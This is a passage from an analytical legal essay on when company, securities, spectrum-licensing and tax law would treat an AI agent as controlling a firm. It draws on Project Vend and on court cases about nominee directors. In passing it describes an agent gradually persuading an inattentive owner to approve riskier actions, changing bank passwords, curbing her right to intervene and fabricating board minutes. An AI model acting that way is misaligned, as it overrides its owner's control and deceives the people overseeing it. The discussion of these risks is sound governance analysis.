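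Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer models and better tools largely ended the loss-making weeks, and the business expanded to New York and London. Claudius found suppliers and set prices by itself, but it couldn't make payments, so a human had to check every purchase. That makes the humans approvers, at level 4. The arrangement was close to version C, with an approval step for spending.

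The staff could also overrule the AI, and sometimes did. Claudius ran a vote to name a second agent that would serve as its chief executive, got confused, and announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected to the job. The people overseeing the project removed him and installed the agent they had chosen. Claudius also could not spend the revenue without a human's help, whatever Anthropic and Andon Labs agreed about it.

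The new chief executive, also a Claude model, was a weak check on Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it arrived, but it approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money in spite of the new chief executive. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots, so a rule that required approval for each decision, but not from a human, would have achieved little here.

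Luna, the agent at Andon Labs' later shop, Andon Market, has wider duties than Claudius had because it also hires the staff. Those duties alone don't determine where it falls on the scale. If a person has to release the wages, that person is an approver. If people only read the logs, though they could close the shop, they are observers. Since the shop is an experiment, somebody can presumably end it and keep the stock and the cash. HurumoAI, the start-up staffed mostly by agents, had no profit for anyone to keep.

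These trials provide useful evidence about C but very little about E, because the people who set up an experiment want to be able to stop it.

### Who is working for whom?

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) helps clarify what an owner loses when she stops deciding. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It distinguishes the entity, which sets the goals, from the system, which the entity uses to achieve them. To be in control, an entity must be able to set its goals and change them later. Its system must be able to sense what is happening, decide what to do and act, and have enough capacity to cope with obstacles. The goals of the system's parts must also fit the overall goal.

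On this account, control comes in levels, and a person can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. The owner in D has given up control over individual deals. She still controls what the firm is for if she can change its goal and the AI will follow the new one, and in that case the AI is her system. In E, the AI decides where the profit goes, so it looks more like the entity, and the woman who signs looks more like part of its system.

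Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. This matters for a legal definition, because a law that counted every company without an effective human controller as AI-controlled would include companies that neither people nor an AI controls. In Project Vend, for example, the two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Nobody was directing the shop at those hours, but the agents could hardly be called its controllers.

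A drawback of their definition for this purpose is that it requires the AI to succeed. An AI that made all of a firm's decisions but made them badly would not control the firm, since it would not reliably achieve its goals. Legislators who want to stop AI systems from holding wealth would probably want the law to cover that AI too. A better legal test is who has the power to decide, regardless of how well they use it.

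*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) draws on agency law, the rules about people who act for others. It contrasts AI systems that work as mere tools with AI agents that take on longer and more open-ended tasks. A tool produces what its user asks for, but an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months must decide much that the instruction leaves out, such as which site to use, what to tell the user, and whether it may pass some of the work to others.

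Kolt cites the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of the American rules, under which an agent acts "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". The definition requires both parties to be persons, so taken literally it excludes software. The AI in every version of the test firm would then be an instrument of whoever uses it, like a cash register, and the definition would not distinguish D from E.

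The definition works well as an analogy, though, because it allows an agent wide discretion. An estate agent who finds the buyer and negotiates the price is still acting for the seller. The owner in D has only delegated, because the AI works on her behalf (she gets the profit) and under her control (she can dismiss it). In E the roles are reversed, because the woman acts on the AI's instructions, for purposes that the AI chooses. No court could formally treat the AI as her principal, because it is not a person, but this is the clearest sense in which it directs her.

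### Four things a definition could measure

A legislature could define control by who starts decisions, who can veto them, who is informed about them, or who can recall the assets. The five versions differ on each of these measures.

| Version | Who starts decisions? | Who can veto them? | Who is informed? | Who can recall the assets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The owner | The owner | The owner | The owner |
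| B | The AI | The owner, who sometimes does | Both | The owner |
| C | The AI, within her limits | The owner, beyond those limits | The AI on deals, the owner on limits | The owner |
| D | The AI | The owner, who never does | The AI | The owner |
| E | The AI | The owner, on paper | The AI | Doubtful |

Who initiates decisions is a poor test by itself. It groups B with E, even though the owner in B considers each proposal and rejects some. Most managers also spend much of their time responding to other people's ideas.

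A veto is easier to write into a statute and to check in a company's records. But D and E both have a human who could refuse, so the existence of a veto does not distinguish between them. A veto that nobody uses may still matter if the AI's proposals would be different without it. Aghion and Tirole make a similar point about people, since in their model an informed principal can always overrule a subordinate.

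The information test comes closest to tracking real authority, and it would separate B from D. But it is hard to prove, because a court would need to know what the owner understood when she clicked. It also counts against an owner who has good reasons not to read the proposals. Even people who do read them may review them poorly, which matters most when somebody is trying to get round the rule.

D and E differ only in the power of recall, and even then the answer for E is "doubtful", because a court might let the owner break her promise. Recall also takes more than the ability to shut the AI down. The observer in Feng's scheme can stop all of the agent's activity, but that does not give her access to the money in the firm's accounts or the goods in its warehouse. If the AI holds the only passwords and nobody else knows who the suppliers are, stopping it could leave the owner unable to run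 her company. A definition based on recall would have to depend on whether she could, in practice as well as in law, dismiss the AI and then get hold of the assets.

An owner can also lose the power of recall without deciding to give it up. Feng and colleagues worry that an agent whose aims differ from its user's could exploit the user's inattention to gain more autonomy, by gradually persuading her to approve riskier actions. In the test firm, the AI might propose changing the bank passwords, or amending the company's rules to limit the owner's right to intervene. The owner in version D, who approves everything unread, would approve this too, and her firm would then be most of the way to version E.

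## Would the control tests of company law recognise an AI in charge?

Courts and regulators often have to work out who really runs a company when its registered owners and directors do not. Nobody wrote their tests with AI in mind, but a legislature that wanted to define AI control would probably borrow one rather than invent its own. This section applies four of them to the test firm: the general definition in American securities law, the British rules on shadow directors, six questions from the American communications regulator, and the accounting rules for companies that run on fixed instructions. For simplicity, it assumes that the firm's owner is also its only director.

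### The power to direct, and the 25 per cent line

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, defines control in its Rule 12b-2. In the text that LegalFix reproduces, control means the direct or indirect power to decide a company's "management and policies", or to make somebody else decide them in a particular way. The power can come from voting shares, a contract, "or otherwise", so a founder whom every director obeys could have control without owning any shares.

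The definition depends on having the power, whether or not anyone uses it. In version C, where the AI acts alone within limits, the owner has the power because she sets the limits and can change them. In version D, the owner approves every proposal unread, but she still has the power because the AI's proposals take effect only as long as she allows it, and she could refuse the next one or dismiss the AI.

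In version E the AI directs both management and policies, and the owner has agreed not to intervene. Software cannot be a party to a contract, so either she made her promise to some other person or company, or it is just an understanding, which the words "or otherwise" would have to cover. The SEC's rules currently apply the definition to persons. If lawmakers let software count as a holder of power, the definition would fit the AI in E fairly well, but the result would still depend on whether her promise was binding.

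Some American courts have used a narrower test for people who sell large shareholdings. They treat the seller as a controller if he can get the company to gather the information and signatures it needs to register the shares for sale. The AI in E would do well on this test because the owner is paid to sign. But the AI in D might do just as well, since its owner approves whatever it sends her.

General wording leaves people unsure whether it covers them, so many statutes add a bright-line rule, a test based on one easily checked fact. American banking law treats one company as controlling another if it has at least 25 per cent of any class of the other's voting shares or controls the election of most of its directors. Regulators can also find control below 25 per cent if a company has a controlling influence over another's management or policies.

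The UK's public register of people with significant control has a similar mixture. A person belongs on it if he holds more than 25 per cent of a company's shares or votes, or can appoint or remove a majority of the board. He also belongs on it if he has the right to exercise, or actually exercises, "significant influence or control" over the company.

The owner holds all the shares and votes in every version of the test firm, so the AI meets none of the percentage thresholds. The words "actually exercises" fit the AI in version E better than the SEC's wording does, because they cover conduct that is not based on a legal right. But the register lists only human beings and certain legal entities, so it cannot list software. Unless some other person is acting through the AI, the firm in version E could file a complete and truthful return without mentioning the AI.

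### Is an AI's output advice or an instruction?

When directors sign whatever somebody else sends them, British law treats that person as a director for many purposes. Section 251 of the Companies Act 2006, in *Part 10 A company's directors*, defines a shadow director as a person on whose "directions or instructions" the directors "are accustomed to act". The directors must follow the instructions habitually, so one obeyed order is not enough. The section makes exceptions for people who give advice in a professional capacity, ministers who issue guidance, and officials who use statutory powers.

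The leading case on how obedient the directors have to be is *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell*, a director disqualification case reported in 2001. As Vistra's *The Deverell case* recounts, the trial judge wanted proof that the board did as it was told and exercised no substantial judgment of its own. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Justice Morritt held that the board's compliance need not be shown to be "mechanical rather than considered". It also did not matter that the directors used their own discretion when the outsider gave no advice, as long as they usually took the advice he gave.

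CMS's *Shadow directors*, a law firm's note on the case, says a shadow director must have real influence over the company's affairs. That influence must cover the company's core activities, but need not cover everything it does. An earlier decision, *Re Kaytech International plc* (1999), also referred to "real influence" and recognised that the person who has it may conceal it. Witney, who writes on the duties of shadow directors, still thinks it is "quite hard" to become one, because it is not enough that directors seek an outsider's advice.

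An AI's output rarely looks like an order. In version D, the software makes a proposal and waits. This matters less after *Deverell*, because advice can also count if the board habitually follows it. If the AI in D were a person, it would probably be a shadow director, since its owner always acts on its proposals, on every subject. The AI in E would qualify even more clearly.

The AI in B might also be a shadow director. Its owner thinks about each proposal and accepts most of them, and the Court of Appeal said that considered compliance also counts. The trial judge's stricter test would have excluded B, because its owner uses her own judgment, but it would still have treated D and E alike. The firm in version C may have no shadow director at all, even though its AI has the most freedom to act. Its owner acts on her own ideas when she sets the limits, and the AI buys the 4,000 kettles itself,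 without telling a director to do anything.

The exception for professional advice would be awkward to apply to an AI. An accountant whose client always follows her advice is not a shadow director, because she gives it as an accountant. An AI may give identical advice, but it belongs to no professional body and holds no licence. If lawmakers extended the exception to any software that does a professional's job, it would probably cover the AI in D, since consultants advise on buying and pricing. If they did not, tax software might count as the shadow director of a shop that always followed it.

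Courts do not have to solve any of this yet, because the statute says "person". Bell (2026), in *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether an AI bot can be a shadow director under Australia's similar rules, and replies that "the short answer is no". A company can be a shadow director because Australian law treats it as a person, but the law does not treat software that way. Bell is Chief Justice of New South Wales, but he said this in a lecture, not a judgment. He also asks why a bot with real influence should escape the standards directors must meet, and how anyone could hold it to account. He suggests that the AI's provider, the company using it, or both might be liable.

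For now, the human directors are legally responsible. Australian directors may delegate their powers to another person, but Bell concludes that this does not include an AI. Nyasulu and Olivier (2025) conclude the same about South Africa, because AI systems have no legal personality there. The business judgment rule protects directors who make honest, informed decisions that turn out badly, but only if they consciously made a decision. Bell therefore doubts that it would protect a director who simply adopts an AI's recommendation.

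The owner in D could therefore lose a valuable defence by approving everything without reading it. But directors owe these duties mainly to the company, and she owns all of it. Unless the company became insolvent and a liquidator took over, she would decide whether it sued her.

The products that companies now sell as AI board members raise little difficulty for these rules. Stevens & Bolton, an English law firm, says that boards mostly use them to prepare for meetings and that English law does not allow an AI to be a director. According to Bell, even Vital, an algorithm that a Hong Kong investment firm announced as a board member in 2014, could observe but not vote.

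### Six questions about a radio licence

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the use of radio frequencies in the United States, and a company needs permission to hand over control of its licence. In *Intermountain Microwave* (1963), the FCC set out six questions for deciding who is really in control. The FCC's *Promoting Efficient Use of Spectrum Through Elimination of Barriers to the Development of Secondary Markets* (2003) lists the questions, which cover the use of facilities and equipment, daily operations, policy decisions (including applications to the FCC), hiring and firing, payment of debts and expenses, and receipt of profits.

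A dispute over an auction shows how control tests apply to companies that look like fronts. In 2014 the FCC offered very small businesses a 25 per cent discount on licences, and two new companies, SNR Wireless and Northstar Wireless, claimed it. According to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit in *SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (2017), they had existed for 14 and eight days when applications closed, and had no officers, directors or revenue. They still won 43.5 per cent of the licences, with bids of $13.3 billion.

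DISH, a large telecommunications company, indirectly owned 85 per cent of both Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless, which described its interest as non-controlling. The D.C. Circuit's second decision, *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022), records that DISH financed about 98 per cent of the winning bids and had agreed to build and run the networks. DISH could also hire and fire many of the workers and take most of the profits, and neither company could pay anyone more than $200,000 a year without its permission.

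The FCC found that DISH was in control on all six questions, so the companies lost discounts worth about $3.3 billion. In 2017 the court accepted that finding but ordered the FCC to give them a chance to renegotiate their agreements. They renegotiated, but the FCC still found that DISH was in control, and the court upheld that decision in 2022.

Each company had the right to sell itself to DISH during a single 30-day period. If it chose not to, it would soon owe billions of dollars that it had no realistic way of paying, so the FCC and the court did not treat this as a real choice. A court could reason the same way about an owner who had the right to dismiss her AI but would bankrupt the firm by doing so, and find that she no longer had the power of recall.

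The six questions give these answers for the test firm:

| Question | Version C | Version D | Version E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has free use of the premises and stock? | The owner | The owner | The AI, in practice |
| Who controls daily operations? | The AI | The AI, if she clicks | The AI |
| Who decides policy? | The owner | The AI, if she clicks | The AI |
| Who hires and dismisses staff? | The AI, within her limits | The AI, if she clicks | The AI |
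| Who is in charge of paying debts? | The AI, within her limits | The AI, if she clicks | The AI, with her signature |
| Who receives the profits? | The owner | The owner | Whoever the AI chooses |

In version E, the owner is not in control on any of the six questions. The AI is in control on five and decides the answer to the sixth. This is about as one-sided as the DISH case, and the FCC would have little trouble finding that the owner was not in charge, although its rules have no category for an AI in charge.

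Version D is a much closer case. The test weighs several facts together and none of them is decisive, so four answers for the AI and two for the owner do not settle the matter. *La Star Cellular Telephone Company* (1992) shows how the FCC has treated passive owners. A company called SJI owned 51 per cent of a joint venture and could appoint three of the five members of its management committee. The venture wanted a licence that the FCC had reserved for applicants controlled by a local telephone company. SJI's group included such a company, but the partner with the other 49 per cent did not qualify.

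SJI had a majority on paper but exercised very little control. After a new investor bought the 49 per cent share in 1987, the committee met once. The investor's staff prepared the budget, paid the bills and filed the tax returns. SJI's president said that he had directed an important amendment to the licence application, but at the hearing he did not know who had calculated the venture's proposed prices or how. He became more involved only after the FCC began to question who was in control, and the FCC gave this no significant weight.

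The companies objected that nobody had ever coerced SJI. The FCC answered that SJI was so passive that there had been no need to. It accepted that a licence holder may delegate its daily work, but only if it really sets policy, as a Texas broadcaster had once proved with the minutes of its board. (The FCC did not rely much on the six questions in *La Star*, because they concern a working network and this one did not exist yet, but it looked for the same sort of evidence.)

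The owner in C resembles the Texas broadcaster, because she wrote the policies that set the limits and the AI follows them. The owner in D looks much more like SJI, because she does not know how the firm sets its prices.

In *La Star*, however, SJI had a partner with its own plans for the business, and the FCC suspected SJI of lending out its eligibility. SJI's passivity was evidence that the company was serving somebody else. The owner in D keeps the profit and is not lending her name to anyone, so her passivity may show only that she trusts her software. Whether she is right to trust it depends on whether the AI has aims of its own. The FCC never had to consider that question about a telephone company's accounting staff.

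This flexibility makes it hard for companies to know in advance how the rules will apply to them. In asking the Supreme Court to take their case, SNR and Northstar (2018) called the FCC's guidance "vague and scattered". They had a strong incentive to say so, since they faced penalties of hundreds of millions of dollars, but the D.C. Circuit had also acknowledged that the rules drew no clear line between acceptable influence and control.

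In 2003 the FCC decided that the six questions were too strict for companies that lease their frequencies to others. Few leases could have passed, because a tenant normally wants to run its own equipment. Under the replacement test, the licence holder keeps control if it handles dealings with the FCC and makes sure that the tenant obeys the rules. It must also know a reasonable amount about what the tenant is doing, and keep the right to inspect the tenant's operations and end the lease.

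This replacement may be better than the original for defining AI control. If the AI is treated as the tenant, the owner in C passes, because she knows what she has allowed and can end it. The owner in D can end the arrangement but does not know enough about it, and the owner in E has promised not to end it. The three versions get three different results, for sensible reasons. A legislature would still have to decide whether the owner's ignorance in D made the firm AI-controlled or was only a reason to tell the owner to pay more attention.

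### Companies on autopilot

Since at least the 1990s, accountants have dealt with companies that nobody seems to run. A parent company has to publish accounts that cover every company it controls, so it can leave out a company's debts if it can claim not to control it. Votes are a good test of control for an ordinary subsidiary, but they worked badly for special-purpose entities, which are companies created for one narrow job, such as holding a pool of loans. The founding contracts settle almost everything such a company will do, so the shareholders have very little to vote on. The business that designed it could own few of the shares and still have set it up for its own benefit.

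The international accounting rules addressed this in 1998 with an interpretation called SIC-12. It required a business to include a special-purpose entity in its accounts if the business controlled the entity "in substance", as IAS Plus' *SIC-12* explains. Better Regulation's *Understanding the purpose and design of an investee* quotes the reasoning that these entities run on "autopilot", which is often evidence that whoever set up the autopilot has already exercised control and is still benefiting from it.

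The autopilot argument works well for a smart contract that trades gold at prices its founder has fixed. But the founder of a company run by an AI agent has usually chosen only a goal, and has not decided in advance, for example, which suppliers to drop. The argument applies to this founder only if choosing the goal counts as making those later decisions, and it is much more convincing if the founder can still change the goal.

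Another difficulty arose when one party had the power and another took the benefit. In 2006 the committee that interprets the standards looked at an entity whose creator had fixed all the decisions and then transferred most of the equity to someone else. According to IAS Plus' *IAS 27*, the committee decided not to take up the question but noted that control has two components, the power to govern and the right to benefits. Businesses went on applying the rules differently, which the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements and IFRS 12 Disclosure of Interests in Other Entities* (2011) gives as the reason for replacing them with a single test for all types of entity.

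Under that test, IFRS 10, an investor controls a company only if it has all of the following:

- **Power**, which means existing rights that let it direct the activities with a significant effect on the company's returns.
- **Variable returns**, which means that it gains or loses according to how the company performs.
- **A link between the two**, so that it can use its power to affect its own returns.

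An investment manager who makes every decision for a fund may still not control it. If he acts mainly for the investors, he counts as their agent under the standard, and the control test applies to them instead.

An AI fails this test at the first step because it has no legal rights. Even if lawmakers waived that requirement, it would fail at the second, because it owns nothing and neither gains nor loses when the firm does well or badly. It may decide where the profit goes, but it does not receive any. Without returns of its own, it cannot have a link between power and returns either. At most it would be an agent, and the accountant would have to identify whom it acts for.

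In versions C and D, the owner controls the company under the test. (Individuals do not publish group accounts, so assume the owner is itself a company.) She can dismiss the AI, she takes the profit, and she can use her position to change the amount. She still has control under the test in D even though she does not read the proposals, which seems right for an owner who has good reasons not to read them.

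In E, the answer depends on where the AI sends the profit. If the profit goes to a man who set up the AI and can still give it new instructions, he is the controller, because he has both the power and the returns. If it stays in the firm, it belongs on paper to the shareholder, and the answer may depend on whether her promise not to intervene is binding. If the AI spends it on computing power or on setting up more firms of the same kind, there may be nobody who has both the power and the returns, and therefore no controller under the test.

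That result matters little to an accountant, because there is no parent company whose investors might be misled. But it is a serious failure for a law against AI wealth, which is mainly meant to stop firms that make money for no human.

The standard's guidance on companies that mostly run themselves could still be useful. Accountants following it look for the decisions that remain. If a company only collects payments on a pool of loans, the important decision is what to do when a borrower stops paying, and whoever makes it may have power over the company. In the test firm, the equivalent question would be who takes over when the bank freezes the account or a supplier sues. An owner who has ignored a thousand routine orders but would deal with the lawsuit herself still has a real part in running the firm.

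The guidance also says that helping to design a company does not by itself give anyone control of it. Some commenters on the draft had wanted design to count as strong evidence of control, and in some cases to be enough on its own. The guidance's rule is better for AI, because otherwise the laboratory that trained a popular model might seem to control every business that used it.

### A controller with no stake

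Lawmakers could adopt the investigative methods of these tests almost unchanged. In *La Star*, the FCC looked beyond the share register and asked who had written the budget and whether the president could explain the prices. A court could ask the owner of an AI-run firm the same questions. Under *Deverell*, a company also cannot escape these tests by labelling every instruction a recommendation.

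The word "person" would have to change, which is easy to do in a statute. Delaware's draft law already counts an AI agent as a person for the purposes of management. Deciding what should follow from a finding that an AI controls a company is harder. A court can disqualify a human shadow director or order him to pay compensation, but disqualifying software would achieve little if the owner could install another copy the next day. The finding would need to have consequences for somebody else, or for the company's assets.

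The assumption that a controller has something to gain is harder to remove. People rarely run a company from behind a nominee unless they want its money or the use of its assets, so tracing the money is usually a good way to find them. An AI may have no account in its own name and no use for a dividend. A definition that required the AI to benefit would miss version E, but one that ignored benefit would lose one of the clearest differences between D and E.

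The test could ask whether the human, rather than the AI, has a stake in the company, which avoids having to decide whether software can benefit from anything. The owner in D has a stake, but the owner in E does not, because she receives a fixed fee. However, many companies are run by people who don't profit from them. A charity's trustees may give away every pound it earns and take nothing for themselves, but that doesn't mean the charity's accounting software is in control.

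## Would the tests of tax law find the real decision-maker?

Tax courts have long experience with directors who sign what other people decide. Many countries tax a company on all its profits if it is resident there, and Britain and Australia can treat a foreign company as resident if its "central management and control" is there. A businessman in London might therefore register a company in Jersey and hire directors there to hold the meetings and sign the papers. If the tax authority thinks he still makes the decisions, it will argue that the company is resident in Britain. A judge has to work out who runs the company before deciding where it is resident.

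In Britain the test now applies mostly to companies registered abroad, according to *INTM120060*, a page in the manual of the tax authority, HMRC. A law about AI control could borrow the part of the test about who decides and ignore the part about where.

### Two boards and a diamond mine

The rule comes from a dispute over De Beers, the diamond company. De Beers registered in the Cape Colony in 1888, mined there and held its shareholders' meetings in Kimberley. Its directors met every week in both Kimberley and London. The Court of Appeal's *De Beers Consolidated Mines, Limited v Howe* (1905) describes how they divided the work. The Kimberley directors ran the mines, paid the wages and could spend up to £25,000 on other things. A majority of all the directors decided how to sell the diamonds, how to develop the mines, what to do with the profits and whom to appoint to the board. Most of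 the directors were in London, and the Kimberley directors' votes had never overturned the London directors' view.

De Beers argued that it resided only where it was registered. The House of Lords rejected this in 1906 and held that the company was resident in Britain. Lord Loreburn said, "A company cannot eat or sleep, but it can keep house and do business," in a speech that Lord Justice Newey quotes in the Court of Appeal's *HMRC v Development Securities plc & others* (2020). A company resides where it carries on its real business, which is where its central management and control actually lies. Judges must decide where that is from how the business runs, regardless of the company's rules.

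Version C of the test firm, where the AI acts alone within the owner's limits, looks a lot like De Beers. The AI is in Kimberley's position, since it does the daily work and can spend up to a fixed amount, and the owner is in London's. On this reasoning, an AI could place every one of the firm's orders and still not control the firm.

In *Unit Construction Co Ltd v Bullock*, reported in 1960, the House of Lords extended the rule. Three Kenyan companies had their own boards, but the boards let the parent company in London make all the important decisions. The parent had no right to do so under the Kenyan companies' constitutions. Viscount Simonds held that this made no difference, because a business managed in London is "not the less managed in London because it ought to be managed in Kenya". He added that ignoring the facts because they were irregular would leave a company with no central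 management at all.

That reasoning would apply well to AI. Software cannot be a director under English law, but it can do a director's job. In version E, where the owner signs for a fixed fee, a judge who refused to consider the AI's role would find that nobody ran the firm.

### Does signing count as deciding?

The cases are harder when the local directors do meet and sign. Ron and Gail Wood owned most of a chain of card shops and expected a large tax bill when they sold it. In July 1996, a company owned by the Woods' family trusts bought a dormant Dutch company called Eulalia, as part of a plan by the Woods' accountants, Price Waterhouse. Eulalia's only director was a trust company from the Dutch banking group ABN AMRO. Five days later, Eulalia bought just under half of the shares in the card business from its new parent for £23.7 million, all on credit. In October it sold them for £30.8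 million. The plan depended on Eulalia being resident outside Britain, and about £12.3 million in tax was at stake.

Price Waterhouse had drafted the purchase agreement, which reached ABN AMRO by fax. The tax commissioners who first heard the case found no evidence that ABN AMRO had considered the price. They held that signing was not enough, because a decision requires some minimum information. The High Court disagreed, as did the Court of Appeal in *Wood & Anor v Inspector of Taxes* (2006), usually called *Wood v Holden*.

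Lord Justice Chadwick reasoned that ABN AMRO's representatives had signed the documents and so must have decided to sign them. He distinguished outsiders who propose, advise and influence from those who dictate, and saw no evidence that anyone had dictated anything. He also reasoned that a decision still counted as one even if it was badly informed. Sir Christopher Staughton stressed that ABN AMRO had both the right and the power to refuse.

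The inference from signing to deciding is weak, since people sign things every day without deciding anything. The High Court judge, Mr Justice Park, had accepted that directors who sign "mindlessly" might not be managing the company. Murray argues in *Degree of Influence* that the Court of Appeal got the case wrong. But the result is easier to defend on the facts. Eulalia was buying from its own parent with an interest-free loan, so it had little reason to haggle, and a large bank is unlikely to take orders from a client's accountants.

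A tribunal soon considered a more compliant director, Johannes Trapman, a Dutch businessman who served unpaid on the board of Laerstate, a Dutch company with a large stake in the British conglomerate Lonrho. The other director was Dieter Bock, a German investor who owned all of Laerstate and was also Lonrho's joint chief executive in London. Bock resigned from Laerstate's board in August 1996, leaving Trapman as the sole director. By early November, Laerstate had used an option to sell its Lonrho shares to the mining company Anglo American for about £258 million.

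The First-tier Tribunal's *Laerstate BV v Revenue & Customs* (2009) found that Bock had made the decisions both before and after he resigned. The company's lawyers took instructions from him. When they needed a formal notice pricing some of the shares at £90.5 million, they faxed it to Trapman and asked him to return it signed by five o'clock. They sent both men the bill but explained it only to Bock. Laerstate could have exercised the option on 9 October, but Trapman waited another 20 days, and neither man explained why. Meanwhile, Bock had written to Anglo American's chief executive about "my shares".

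The tribunal described a scale of involvement, from directors who sign anything to directors who make an informed choice. The last column shows where the test firm's owners would probably fall on it.

| What the directors do | Have they made a decision? | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Sign without looking at the document | No | D and E |
| Know what the document is, but do not consider whether to sign it, or know too little for anyone to decide | No | D and E, if the owner glances at the title |
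| Consider it with the bare minimum of information | Yes, though a poor one | B, at worst |
| Consider it with enough information | Yes | B |

A sale of shares would require at least some knowledge of whether the price was sensible, or some advice about it. Careful reading is not enough. Trapman once noticed small differences between two drafts of a letter and asked the lawyers about them, but the tribunal treated this as administrative work.

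*Laerstate* is hard to reconcile with *Wood v Holden*, because ABN AMRO does not seem to have known much about the price of the card shops either. The tribunal in *Laerstate* suggested that the Court of Appeal had meant directors with too little information, not directors with almost none. The Court of Appeal's judgment carries more authority, since a First-tier Tribunal decision does not bind other courts.

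### Directors who carry out another man's decisions

*Bywater Investments Limited v Commissioner of Taxation* (2016), a High Court of Australia case, concerned companies whose directors lived abroad and did what an Australian resident told them. Three of the companies were registered in the Bahamas and the United Kingdom. According to the Court's outline of the case, their ultimate parents were two Cayman Islands companies whose sole shareholder was Peter Borgas, who lived in Switzerland. Borgas was also a director of all three companies, so on paper he appeared to be in charge.

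But a man named Gould made the decisions in Australia, and the directors carried them out. The High Court of Australia held unanimously that the companies were resident there. According to the University of Melbourne's note on the case, the location of the companies' formal organs could not settle where they were resident when Gould was really managing them from elsewhere.

*Bywater* is the closest of these cases to version E, with Gould in the AI's place. Such arrangements may be common. The case involved only about $14 million in tax, but *Corporate tax residency after Bywater Investments* (2017) cites press reports that it would help with related audits of businesses that owed more than $300 million.

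Directors can also leave a decision to someone else even if they give it some thought. In 2004 the British property group Development Securities owned companies and buildings worth less than it had paid for them. PricewaterhouseCoopers devised a plan to increase the losses for tax purposes. Three new Jersey subsidiaries would buy the assets for their original cost plus an allowance for inflation, far more than they were worth. Directors living in Britain would then replace the Jersey directors. The plan would work only if the subsidiaries were resident in Jersey when they agreed to buy.

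The Jersey directors checked that the purchases were legal before signing, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Central management and control and SPVs* (2020), but the purchases made no commercial sense for the subsidiaries. A tribunal found that the directors had followed the parent's instructions, so the subsidiaries were resident in Britain. A higher tribunal reversed that decision, but the Court of Appeal restored it in 2020. It seems that a director who considers only whether a deal is lawful, not whether it is a good idea, may have left the decision to somebody else.

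However, the judgment is a weak basis for a general rule. The companies had not filed a respondent's notice, which lets the winner of the previous round give the appeal court further reasons to uphold its win. Hughes and Kanczula (2021) argue in *Definitely maybe* that this omission greatly weakens the judgment as a guide to the test.

### The line between influence and giving up the decision

Under these cases, an outsider can devise the plan, draft the documents, tell the directors what he wants and fully expect them to agree. The directors still make the decision if they consider whether to go ahead, have the minimum information anyone would need to decide, and are able to refuse. They don't make it if the outsider bypasses them, dictates to them, or sends them papers that they sign without considering the merits. Proskauer's *Court of Appeal decides that Jersey companies were UK tax resident*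 (2020) warns that the distinction can be fine and that the answer depends mainly on the facts.

In version B, the AI recommends each move and the owner sometimes refuses. She is clearly in control under all of these cases, and the AI is in much the same position as Price Waterhouse. This is a better result than under the shadow director rules, which might treat the AI as a director because she usually takes its advice.

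Version D, where the owner approves everything unread, is harder to classify. Under *Laerstate* she makes no decisions about what the firm buys and sells, but under Staughton's reasoning in *Wood v Holden* she might, because she has the right and the power to refuse. A judge who followed *Laerstate* would probably conclude that the AI was running the firm, even if she had sensible reasons to let it.

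The owner in E has even less claim to be in control than the owner in D. But a test based only on how people approve documents would give the same result for both. *De Beers* offers a way to distinguish them, because the matters decided in London included the use of the profits and the choice of directors. The owner in D keeps the profit and can dismiss the AI, while the owner in E has given up both.

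A regulator who proved that the owner in E never reads anything would still not have proved that the AI is in charge, because someone else, such as her husband, might be reading the proposals for her. In *Wood v Holden*, similarly, the commissioners never said who had made the decisions if ABN AMRO had not, and the tax authority had no positive evidence that anyone else had.

### What evidence would a court want?

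Minutes are poor evidence of who made a decision. Laerstate's lawyers produced a long list of resolutions and signatures from outside Britain, and the tribunal declined to decide the case on that basis. Several of the minutes recorded decisions by Trapman alone. Another set approved an agreement that Bock was still negotiating. An AI could easily fabricate tidier minutes for a meeting that never happened.

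A court would learn more from what information the owner received before she approved a deal. In *Laerstate*, the lawyers' faxes and bills showed that the important papers went to Bock. In the test firm, a court could ask whether the owner got the price, the alternatives and some reason to prefer one of them, and whether she opened the file. It could also ask the bank and the suppliers whom they contact when something goes wrong.

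Software could provide better evidence of time spent than any of these judges had. If a log shows that the owner opened a 40-page supply contract and approved it three seconds later, she cannot have considered it. Approving a routine order of kettles in three seconds would be much weaker evidence that she hadn't considered it, especially if she had already decided how many kettles the firm should stock.

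A history of refusals would help her, but a lack of them should not count heavily against her, since a good AI may give her nothing to refuse. An earlier British tax case, *Untelrab*, referred to whether the directors would have refused an improper or unwise transaction. The First-tier Tribunal in *Laerstate* thought this question unnecessary, but added that if directors do something inadvisable because a shareholder wants it, that suggests the decision was the shareholder's. For the test firm, records of bad deals may therefore be the most revealing, since the owner in D, unlike the owner in E, has a reason to object to them.

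This kind of evidence is slow to collect. The Court of Appeal decided *Wood v Holden* ten years after the transactions. *Laerstate* took 13 years and *Development Securities* took 16. By the time of the *Laerstate* hearing, Trapman was too ill to give evidence in person. Electronic logs would shorten some arguments about what people remember, but a firm run by an AI could make and move a lot of money in ten years.

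### Who commands the money, and who enjoys it?

Another test in American tax law identifies the person behind an asset by who commands it and benefits from it, rather than by meetings. In *Corliss v. Bowers* (1930), a man had put property in a trust that paid its income to his wife, but he could cancel the trust at any time. The Supreme Court allowed the government to tax him on the income even though his wife had received it. Justice Holmes reasoned that, for tax purposes, the details of legal title matter less than actual command over the property. He compared the man, who could have stopped the payments but chose not to, to someone who tells his bank to pay a friend until further notice.

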